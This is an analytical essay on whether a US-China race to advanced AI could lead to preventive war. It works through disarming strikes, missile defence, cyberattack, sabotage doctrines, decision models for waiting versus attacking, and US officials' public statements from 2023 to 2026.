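Pimpale makes a similar argument about the cost of missile defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But he predicts only a tenfold fall, to $1 million. The interceptor would then cost the same as the missile, and cheap decoys would give the attacker the advantage again.

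Even a tenfold fall in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's figures. Research and overheads make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending at the two American rocket companies whose accounts he uses. If AI cut both to zero, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and components. Pimpale thinks it could, because design and testing account for much of the price of a specialised part. He cites a satellite navigation sensor that can sell for over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. He expects larger savings on defence products, which carry heavy paperwork and security costs.

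The attacker Pimpale describes would use the defence only against missiles that survived the first strike, which is much easier than stopping a whole arsenal. The defence would still have to be almost perfect. According to Winter-Levy, a submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If one submarine with 200 warheads escaped and the defence stopped 99 per cent of them, two would get through on average.

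A country that feared its missiles would no longer work could also deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones released near ports, and small devices smuggled in along drug routes. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, which he attributes partly to Russian worries about American missile defence. These options are unpleasant for a leader in Washington or Beijing, but far less dangerous than bombing a nuclear power.

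### Cyberattack

An attacker that could stop launch orders from reaching the weapons would not need to find them all first. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to take over a country's early-warning and launch systems outright, but that it could confuse or delay them. He cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities. A short delay could matter because a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes.

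Fearon replies that governments can isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. He adds that an attacker could disable communications only temporarily and would then have to overthrow the government or launch a physical attack, which would again require finding the weapons. Fearon admits he does not know what could be done if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the launch system. He doubts that nuclear weapons would even be among the five worst problems in such a world.

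Weisiger points to Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal but has not disabled Ukrainian society. But this is evidence about human hackers, and Weisiger considers cyber operations the area where AGI would most plausibly outperform people. Cyberattack is also the mechanism that depends least on new factories, satellites or ships, so a sudden advance in AI could affect it first.

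### Automated research and the length of a lead

All these threats are much weaker if the defender has similar AI, because it could use that AI to hide weapons and repair software. The defender would lose this protection if its rival had a long lead, which an intelligence explosion might create. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, but *Against racing to AGI* suggests that better algorithms might avoid them, at least for a while.

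According to the same paper, the country behind might keep up by training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, or by stealing that model. The paper put AI companies at levels two to three in 2025 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level five would stop the best-resourced state hackers. A thief would also need the skill to use and improve the stolen system, and enough chips to run many copies. Where theft is possible, the country behind would lose much less by attempting it than by going to war.

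Graylin says Chinese companies come within 2 or 3 per cent of American results on benchmark tests, although China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year and the United States over $1 trillion. The gap might still be larger in automated research, where a lead could compound. Graylin doubts it would compound very fast, because an intelligent system still has to run experiments in the real world to learn anything new, and these take time.

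Armed forces also adopt technology slowly. Mueller assumes it would take more than a few years after AGI's arrival to integrate it widely into economies and militaries. Fearon explains that this takes time because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other. If both are right, the lagging country would have years to copy the technology or strengthen its nuclear forces.

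### What a lead could win without disarming anyone

Even if nuclear deterrence holds, superhuman AI could help its owner win limited conflicts. Fearon gives the example of better targeting that helps China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He compares such gains to those Azerbaijan made with drones when it conquered Nagorno-Karabakh. Such a Chinese success would damage American primacy without threatening the survival of the United States. If the United States had the lead in AI, Beijing could lose its hope of taking Taiwan, which it claims as Chinese territory.

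Even these victories might not come easily. Weisiger argues that competent opponents make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. The German plan that defeated France in 1940 depended on deception, and the French and British could have encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have found the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed. Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets, and armies have to keep replacing the equipment they lose. Military strength also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

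Superhuman AI might also speed up a rival's economic growth. Fearon argues that an economic boom would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed one, so its direct effect is on prosperity. Over time, the boom could also affect primacy by helping the rival pay for larger armed forces and attract allies.

### Whether the winner would use its power

A decisive advantage threatens a rival's survival only if its owner would use it that way. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the United States exploits its AI to undermine another country's survival. They ask how Washington could convince adversaries it would show restraint, and identify two difficulties, both forms of the commitment problem.

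The power-shift problem is that a guarantee that looks large today may be trivial later. If the United States deposited a tenth of its annual output with a third party, and AI then made its economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth only a hundredth of its new annual output. Other countries would also find it harder to punish a government that no longer needed them. The type-shift problem is that the government's aims may change, as new leaders take office or existing ones become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

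Patell and Guest study this with a game in which an aggressive government would gain V_D from dominating its rivals but suffer a penalty, m, for breaking its promise not to. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V_D. If domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 60, it breaks the promise and gains 40. In the basic game, the adversary can never tell an aggressive government from a restrained one by its signals, because the aggressive one can copy them. For example, if a restrained government spent money in advance to show good faith, an aggressive one would spend it too, avoid being attacked and then dominate its rivals anyway. A sufficiently large penalty works by making restraint the better choice for both kinds of government.

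Penalties that large are hard to find. One proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. Another is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Both require technical work and go far beyond what Washington would be likely to accept now.

Reassuring an adversary is easier when it is unsure about the technology. Suppose the adversary would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 30 in a preventive war that stopped the American project. If it is certain that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will get one, it refrains from attacking only if it puts the chance of being trampled below 30 per cent. If it gives each of those two conditions a 70 per cent chance, the limit rises to about 61 per cent. If it gives each an even chance, its expected loss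 from waiting is at most 25, so it would refrain even if it were sure that a dominant United States would trample it. Promises also need to last only as long as the advantage, so an adversary that expects to catch up may not need permanent guarantees.

Some American assurances may still fail because Beijing does not separate companies from the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. An American president facing a Chinese lead would have similar, perhaps stronger, doubts about Chinese assurances. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make American promises more credible by tightening its control over the use of force, but no Chinese institution has similar power over the Party leadership.

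### What leaders believe about the stakes

A mistaken belief about the stakes can make a threat as credible as a correct belief can. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect than on how close AGI is or what it would actually do. Weisiger likewise thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. The same leader could fear for their country's survival, primacy or prosperity, depending on which claims seem convincing.

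| If the leader believes that a rival's AI will | Washington would fear for | Beijing would fear for |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm a nuclear power | Survival | Survival |
| Turn citizens against their government | Social cohesion | Party rule |
| Win limited wars | Primacy, especially in the western Pacific | Its claim to Taiwan and its regional ambitions |
| Bring very fast growth | Prosperity, and eventually primacy | Prosperity, and possibly the Party's legitimacy |
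| Give only a brief lead | A temporary disadvantage | A temporary disadvantage |

A leader can also fear a disarming strike that no sensible rival would attempt. The attacker needs to be almost certain of success, and Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI's claim to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. The potential victim has much less evidence and much more to lose by being wrong. A 10 per cent chance that the rival could and would strike might be enough to alarm its leader. Fearon's arguments are therefore better evidence that a disarming strike is unlikely than that leaders will feel safe from one.

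A frightened government would have several options short of war. Pimpale expects it to build more nuclear weapons, shorten the time allowed for launch decisions and prepare to fire on warning of an attack. He also thinks it might target the rival's AI and chip industries. He warns that expanding the arsenal could become unaffordable if the leader in AI can counter each new weapon for less than it costs to build. The government might then conclude that its position will only get worse. Mueller compares this to Japan's desperation in 1941 and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI could feel the same way.

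He advises the country in the lead to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its military power. But he admits that the US government has a smaller voice on the subject than companies and individuals who want to attract investment.

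## Uncertain stakes and the reasons to wait

The opening inequality compared attacking today with never attacking, but a leader who is unsure what a rival's AI would threaten can also wait, gather intelligence and attack later if the danger looks real. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. It is greatest when acting would be damaging and hard to reverse, as bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be. If the project turned out to have been harmless, the leader could not undo the attack or the war that followed.

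### What a year's delay is worth

In the opening example, the leader put the chance of danger (q) at 0.4, the loss if the danger is real (V) at 100, the loss from attacking (C) at 30 and the share of the danger that an attack would remove (s) at 0.8. The expected loss from attacking now is 38, made up of 30 from the attack and 8 (0.4 × 0.2 × 100) from the danger that remains. The expected loss from never attacking is 40 (0.4 × 100).

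Suppose instead that the leader will know in a year whether the project is dangerous. By then the rival will have dispersed and protected its data centres, so an attack would remove only 60 per cent of the danger. There is a 60 per cent chance that the project turns out not to be dangerous, in which case the leader does nothing and loses nothing. If it is dangerous, the leader attacks, losing 30 from the attack and 40 from the danger that remains. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.4 × 70, or 28. This is 10 less than the expected loss from attacking now, because waiting has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding an unnecessary attack.

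Let s′ be the share of the danger that the later attack would remove. If the answer is certain and the cost of attacking stays the same, waiting beats attacking now when

q × V × (s − s′) < (1 − q) × C.

The left side is the expected loss from attacking less effectively, and the right side is the expected loss avoided by not attacking a harmless project. In the example, waiting is better if 40 × (0.8 − s′) is less than 18, which is true when a later attack would remove more than 35 per cent of the danger.

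Leaders who are fairly sure of the danger gain less from waiting. If a later attack would remove 60 per cent of the danger, they should wait only if q is below 0.6. Delay may also raise the cost of an attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better security could rule out covert sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile strikes as a deterrent. In the example, waiting remains the better choice until the cost of the later attack reaches 55.

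### Wrong answers and late answers

Real intelligence is never certain. Suppose the agencies' report is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the project is dangerous or harmless, and the leader attacks only if the report is alarming. The leader then has a 12 per cent chance of attacking a harmless project and an 8 per cent chance of leaving a dangerous one alone. The expected loss from waiting is 34, which is still better than attacking now. Waiting loses this advantage if the report is right only two times in three.

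By the time leaders are certain, it can also be too late for an attack to remove much of the danger. In the last two rows of the table, the share of the danger that an attack would remove is assumed to fall by 20 percentage points a year.

| Choice | Share a later attack would remove | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | – | 38 |
| Never attack | – | 40 |
| Wait one year for a certain answer | 60% | 28 |
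| Wait one year for a report that is right 80% of the time | 60% | 34 |
| Wait one year for a report that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 40 |
| Wait two years for a certain answer | 40% | 36 |
| Wait three years for a certain answer | 20% | 40 |

An attack after three years would do 30 units of harm and prevent only 20, so the leader would not order one even after learning that the worst case is true.

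The risk of acting too late matters more when the stakes are higher. Suppose the leader expects to know for certain in a year but fears that an attack may be useless by then. With V at 100, attacking now is the better choice only if the chance of an attack becoming useless is above about 83 per cent, but with V at 200, a 6 per cent chance is enough. Leaders who fear for their country's survival therefore have much less reason to wait, even when they have the same intelligence as other leaders.

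### What a leader could observe

These calculations assume that waiting produces useful information. In AI, a year might bring only a better commercial product whose significance is still disputed. Participants in an expert discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that definitions of AGI based on benchmark tests were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work independently for long periods, or affect military outcomes. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely. Stokes, who proposed preparing for strikes on Chinese data centres, has urged US agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, which suggests he does not think they have a settled standard.

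The most important capabilities may be the hardest to see. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images can reveal a data centre's capacity but not the algorithms it runs. He expects this problem to grow as companies keep their best models internal for longer, though spies inside a project could still learn a good deal about it. He thinks more openness would probably reduce the risk of war, but admits it could increase the risk if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than it had feared.

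One reader replied to Delaney that even superintelligence would look mostly like a benign commercial product, with its military uses developing slowly and out of sight. To other governments, it might resemble the spread of computers through armed forces more than the invention of nuclear weapons. Another reader, who had studied whether a country that alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, put the chance below 10 per cent, while Delaney puts it above 50 per cent. Online comments are weak evidence about the technology, but a leader's advisers could easily disagree as much.

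Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a rival's progress is hard to observe. He argues that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely too heavily on counting chips, computing power and data centres, when progress may come from better algorithms or more efficient use of data. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with far less money and infrastructure than leading American models required.

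Arnold sees three further difficulties. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. It may also be spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. The spying needed to track it could itself cause a crisis, because agents who monitor a rival's project can also steal from it.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model architecture and learn of a breakthrough too late. Arnold adds that a country fearing sabotage would want to hide its progress and might spread false information to appear further behind, which would make a missed breakthrough more likely.

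Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, part of a RAND project, that even a well-informed leader would find no obvious threshold at which to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, such as biology and strategic decision-making, where cause and effect are harder to untangle. He therefore expects no single moment to give one country complete dominance. He accepts that leaders might still act on a mistaken belief in such a moment, but he sees little sign that either government currently expects one.

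He also doubts that an attack would work, because he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a rival that reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack altogether. He had raised the missing threshold earlier with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

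### Red lines as an answer

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which they call "intelligence recursion". This means fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's research by people with AI assistance. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge number of AI systems in a rival country were designing the next generation by themselves. They agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold.

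They add that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Governments could start with a vague warning and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from limited sabotage that it had gone too far. A rival that responded by protecting its project and refusing to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions.

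Under this last suggestion, a leader would use the lower rungs of the ladder to gain information. Sabotaging a training run slows the project, and the rival's reaction may show what it wants. But the leader would learn little about what the finished system could do, and even a peaceful government might protect its data centres after an attack.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would notice if it failed. Recursion would take place on a company's own computers, and companies may pass through many stages between using AI assistants and handing all their research over to AI. A leader who sets a red line therefore still needs a way to know whether the rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose verification measures such as inspections of data centres, but states would have to agree to those first. They also say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence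 dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but it doesn't help a leader determine whether a rival has crossed the line.

The usefulness of the red line also depends on how long recursion lasts. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argued that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If they are right, a leader who receives an early report of recursion might have time to check it before acting.

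### When uncertainty speeds a government up

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University and the American University of the Middle East, argues that competition can eliminate the value of waiting. His paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, builds on the theory of real options, which applies the mathematics of financial options to investments. In the standard theory, greater uncertainty gives an investor more reason to delay an irreversible investment. Even competitors may both hold back.

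Tan's model describes two countries racing to deploy AGI, not one attacking the other's project. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, its AGI is safe and it gains G. If the AGI is unsafe, both countries lose D. The country that comes second gets almost none of the gain. More time for safety research raises π, but never to 1.

Suppose G is 50, D is 200, I is 10 and π is 0.8, and the second country gains nothing.

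- The country that deploys first expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, or −10.
- The country that lets its rival deploy expects −0.2 × 200, or −40.

Each side would rather deploy first, although it expects a net loss from doing so. The expected loss from catastrophe is 40 whether a side comes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first beats coming second whenever G is above 10 / 0.8, or 12.5, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if G is above (10 + 40) / 0.8, or 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A worse potential catastrophe widens this region: if D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5.

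For the same reason, he doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, unless governments responded by changing the rewards. It could speed up the race if each government believed that its own AI was safer. A country that put its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 would see a further advantage of 0.1 × 200, or 20, in deploying first.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The figure of −40 applies only if the rival is certain to deploy when the other country holds back. If the rival might also hold back, and neither country loses anything when neither deploys, waiting is better as long as the rival's chance of deploying is below one in four. Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose their pace and find that mutual restraint can be stable when the shared danger is large enough. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already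 under way.

The assumption that the second country gets almost nothing also conflicts with Fearon's and Mueller's expectation that economies and armed forces will adopt AGI slowly. The paper compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves calculating the value of waiting to future research.

Tan's result does not directly apply to a preventive attack, because a leader who does not attack usually avoids the harm of war. In his nuclear model, a larger potential disaster does discourage a first strike. Tan's result is therefore better evidence that leaders may rush to build AGI than that they will rush to bomb a rival's project.

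The difference shrinks if leaders expect to be attacked themselves. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government wants to strike first because it fears that the other will strike once it believes superintelligence is close. In the opening example, the loss from waiting a year for a certain answer is 28. If a rival's attack during that year would add 30 to the leader's losses, attacking now becomes the better choice when the chance of that attack is more than one in three. The rival's fear may therefore be enough to change the leader's decision, even if the leader has learned nothing new about the rival's AI.

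A fast intelligence explosion would be another reason to hurry. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, and Abecassis is right that this could happen in days or weeks, clear evidence of danger might come too late for an attack to help. Leaders who expected this would have to act on weak evidence or accept the risk.

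### Delay that weakens a threat and delay that ends in a rush

Waiting weakens a threat if it brings no clearer evidence. In the opening example, a leader who learns nothing in the first year still puts q at 0.4, but an attack would now remove only 60 per cent of the danger. Its benefit is 0.4 × 0.6 × 100, or 24, which is less than the loss of 30 it would cause, so an attack that was barely justified a year earlier no longer is. A rival that expects this has an incentive to release its products gradually and reveal little about its most advanced work. According to Rehman and colleagues, even a credible threat might fail, because the rival would be about as badly off stopping its AI programme as losing it to sabotage.

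Waiting leads to a rushed attack when alarming news arrives just as the chance to act is disappearing. Suppose a report raises q to 0.7, and an attack this week would remove 60 per cent of the danger. The expected loss from attacking now is 30 + 0.7 × 40, or 58. If an attack would be just as effective next month, waiting until then for a certain answer would reduce the expected loss to 0.7 × 70, or 49, and the leader should wait. If an attack next month would remove only 20 per cent of the danger, the answer would come too late to use, and the expected loss from waiting would be 70. The leader therefore attacks now, despite a 30 per cent chance that the project is harmless. The threat of attack has become credible, but the rival may have no time to respond, and the commitment problem would make any last-minute promise to stop hard to believe.

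The same government could move from one situation to the other within weeks. Tan expects a similar shift in a closely monitored race. Reliable inspections would calm both countries while neither was near AGI, because each would know it had time for safety research. Once inspectors reported that one was nearly ready, the other might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Contributors to the Perry World House and RAND collection disagree about whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. In the example, ambiguity encourages patience as long as the leader can still act later, and becomes dangerous when the leader is about to lose that option.

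### Riding out the transition

If leaders may never know when to attack, a government can try to avoid ever needing to. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), published by RAND in April, proposes that the United States do this by making American AI projects more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, not to win the race or slow it down.

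In the opening example, an attack is worthwhile only if V, the loss from a rival's success, is above 93.75. If better defences reduced V to 70, the expected loss would be 35.6 from attacking now and 28 from never attacking, so the leader could leave the project alone without first settling how dangerous it is. Resilient data centres would also give a rival less reason to attack the United States.

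Mazarr's similar proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, although he admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. It would also include better intelligence and continued investment in AI, so that neither country feared falling decisively behind. Another RAND paper argues that resilience could bring a competitive advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common.

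An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the Rideout proposals in more detail. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller warn that a sprint to AGI relies on several assumptions at once:

- the United States gets there first;
- the benefits come quickly;
- rivals do not attack;
- the lead lasts;
- society copes with the disruption.

If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

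The reviewer's main objection is that rapidly self-improving AI could leave a resilient but slower country helpless. The reviewer also sees a contradiction in doubting that spies could detect that AGI is near while proposing an intelligence centre to detect dangerous uses of it. This second objection is weaker, because spies can observe the tests and production that a new missile or drone has to go through, though it has more force for cyberweapons, which may give no warning before their first use.

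The reviewer suggests that Beijing could mistake American efforts to protect data centres for preparation to seize a technological monopoly. If a rival protected its project against sabotage after receiving warnings and demands for talks, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as evidence of hostile intent. If Chinese leaders already feared an American lead, seeing the data centres become harder to attack could persuade them that they had to act soon or lose the chance.

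## US presidents' and senior officials' stated views, 2023 to 2026

An American attack on a Chinese AI project would need the president's order. Presidents and their senior officials have often talked about AI in public since 2023, and the losses they mention give some idea of how bad they think a Chinese lead would be. A few describe a threat to the country's survival or its people's freedom, while others describe a loss of primacy or prosperity. Many praise American leadership in AI without explaining what would happen if it ended.

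### The Biden administration

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt mostly with harms that AI could cause regardless of who built it, such as fraud, discrimination and help for the makers of biological weapons. A year later, he addressed competition between states in a national security memorandum, warning that giving up the country's technological edge would greatly harm national security, undermine American foreign policy and erode human rights and democratic norms around the world. In his farewell address in January 2025, he said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. He presented falling behind as a serious loss of American primacy, but not as a threat to the country's survival.

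Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave Axios a darker warning in the administration's last days. His interviewers, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, called the contest with China potentially existential, but the harms Sullivan himself listed were the spread of extremely lethal weapons, mass job losses and a flood of misinformation. He wanted the United States to beat China and shape the rules for using AI, partly to stop "bad actors" from using it to cause a catastrophe. Terrorists or a careless company could cause such a catastrophe, and bombing Chinese data centres would not remove either danger.

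### The Trump administration in 2025

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's approach at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the United States led in AI and planned to keep its lead. He warned other governments that buying technology from authoritarian states could put them under a foreign power's control.

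Three months later, Vance came much closer to describing a threat to survival. Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). Few senior officials seem to have gone further in public. But Vance phrased this as a question while explaining why a pause would be difficult, and he did not propose stopping China by force.

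The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens with a statement by Donald Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan compares the contest to the space race, in which the losing side lost prestige but was in no danger of conquest. In a speech launching the plan, Trump declared that America would win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* objected that the race had "no clear prize or finish line", unlike building an atomic bomb before Hitler or putting a man on the moon.

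Two of Trump's advisers then rejected the scenario in which losing would be most dangerous. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. Those predictions had the leading model improving itself and leaving its competitors far behind, but Sacks saw the best models clustering at similar levels of performance. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and that events had effectively disproved it. Their views imply a low q in the opening inequality, at least for the near future.

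They wrote this more than a year ago, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, and may have changed their minds since. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that AI across the industry had begun to help build its successors.

The National Security Strategy of December 2025 lists preventing an adversary from dominating the Middle East and its oil and gas as a vital interest of the United States. In the same list, the administration's stated aim for AI is only that American technology and standards "drive the world forward". Another passage names AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power. The strategy treats AI as important to American primacy, but its commitment to keep a hostile power from controlling the Gulf has no equivalent for preventing a Chinese lead in AI.

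### 2026

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a press article on Senator Jim Banks's website. Bessent described himself as the administration's "point person" on economic relations with China and one of several on AI policy. His remark is the clearest official statement that a Chinese lead would be the worst outcome, but he was only ranking AI's risks against each other, and someone who thought they were all modest could say the same.

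Trump's most quoted line, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", came on 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development or more oversight. TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* reproduces the post, in which he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. In the quoted line he seems to claim that the race will decide everything, without specifying what the loser would lose.

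The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social, Dropping Nine Posts About Iran* (2026) reports that in other posts that day, Trump called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil, gold or the internet, and told his critics not to "kill the Golden Goose". He called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a hoax. He also wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, and presented this as a reason for America not to hold back either.

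Eight days later he repeated the slogan to the United Nations General Assembly, using the technology's new name. As quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he said that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", and that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. He rejected any international scheme to control the technology and said he would not stifle something that many people expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

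Xi came to Washington that week for a summit, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump wrote beforehand that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). He may have meant that he would accept no new limits, or that he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 26 September, as the summit ended, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

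At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump told the other leaders that superintelligence offered people worldwide extraordinary opportunities for prosperity, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He called it almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management, and again opposed any global regulation.

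Trump also gave Fox News an interview in Shenzhen. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'* reports that he stressed how much business the two countries do and defended selling China some chips, though not the most advanced ones. He said he didn't know whether he would agree to stop spying on China if Beijing asked. Trump openly accepts espionage, the first step on the MAIM ladder, at least as a general practice. He didn't say whether American spies were watching Chinese AI projects.

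The table shows the main stake in each statement.

| Date | Speaker or document | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden's memorandum | Primacy |
| January 2025 | Sullivan | Primacy, plus catastrophic misuse by anyone |
| February 2025 | Vance in Paris | Primacy and prosperity |
| May 2025 | Vance to Douthat | Survival, as a possibility |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Primacy and prosperity |
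| August 2025 | Sacks and Krishnan | None |
| December 2025 | National Security Strategy | Primacy |
| June 2026 | Bessent | Primacy |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump's posts | Prosperity, and primacy in the slogan |
| 22 September 2026 | Trump at the United Nations | Primacy and prosperity |
| November 2026 | Trump at APEC | Prosperity |

### Whether a Chinese lead would be intolerable

None of these officials said that the United States would use force to prevent a Chinese lead in AI. Several came close to calling such a lead intolerable, in strong words such as the Action Plan's "imperative" and Vance's "enslaved". Members of Congress have used similar language. Senator Jim Banks said that the country must not lose the race to its "biggest adversary". *China 'respects' Trump's decision to refer to artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (Hagstrom, 2026) attributed the same view to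 Trump, but in Fox News's words. Even if that attribution is accurate, such language may not show a willingness to risk war, since politicians also say that the country must not lose a trade dispute or an election.

They concluded that the United States should move faster. They called for more data centres, more electricity, lighter regulation and, in some cases, tighter limits on the chips China can buy. These policies make sense both to a leader who thinks losing would be terrible and to one who mostly wants investment.

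Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was unusual in explaining how a small Chinese lead could do harm. At a Hudson Institute event in June 2026, he argued that if America is six days ahead, it can use a new model to find and repair the holes in its own computer systems, but if China is six days ahead, it can use that time to exploit them. This is a plausible account of how a lead might matter, and it would justify a lot of spending on cyber defence, but it is a much weaker reason to risk nuclear war. Mast also has no authority to order an attack.

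Trump has made a preventive threat in public, against Iran. In the same speech to the United Nations, he said that he had "no interest in leaving dangers to grow for another day" and that problems only become harder to solve if they fester. Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026) quotes him applying this to Iran, which he said he would never allow to have a nuclear weapon, and asking his audience to imagine the regime carrying out terror attacks "from behind a nuclear shield". The United States had already gone to war with Iran by then. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he said he had to choose whether to make a deal or "annihilate the Islamic Republic".

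On Iran, he named an outcome he would not accept, explained why it would be unbearable and threatened war. He made no such threat over Chinese AI, saying instead that America was winning. He may not consider Chinese AI dangerous, or he may see no need for threats while his own country is ahead. He may also be more careful with China because it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The speech does not show which of these is right. If he was worried about retaliation, the lack of a threat is better evidence of how dangerous he thinks an attack would be than of what he thinks is at stake.

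### What "by a lot" implies

Trump has claimed a large lead over China for more than a year. He opened a dinner for technology executives in September 2025 by saying that the country was leading China "by a lot", according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025). He then asked several of the executives how much they planned to invest. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at least $600 billion by 2028, and Tim Cook of Apple gave the same total. "That's a lot of jobs," Trump replied to Cook. Before taking questions from reporters, he said the country was leading "because of the people around the table".

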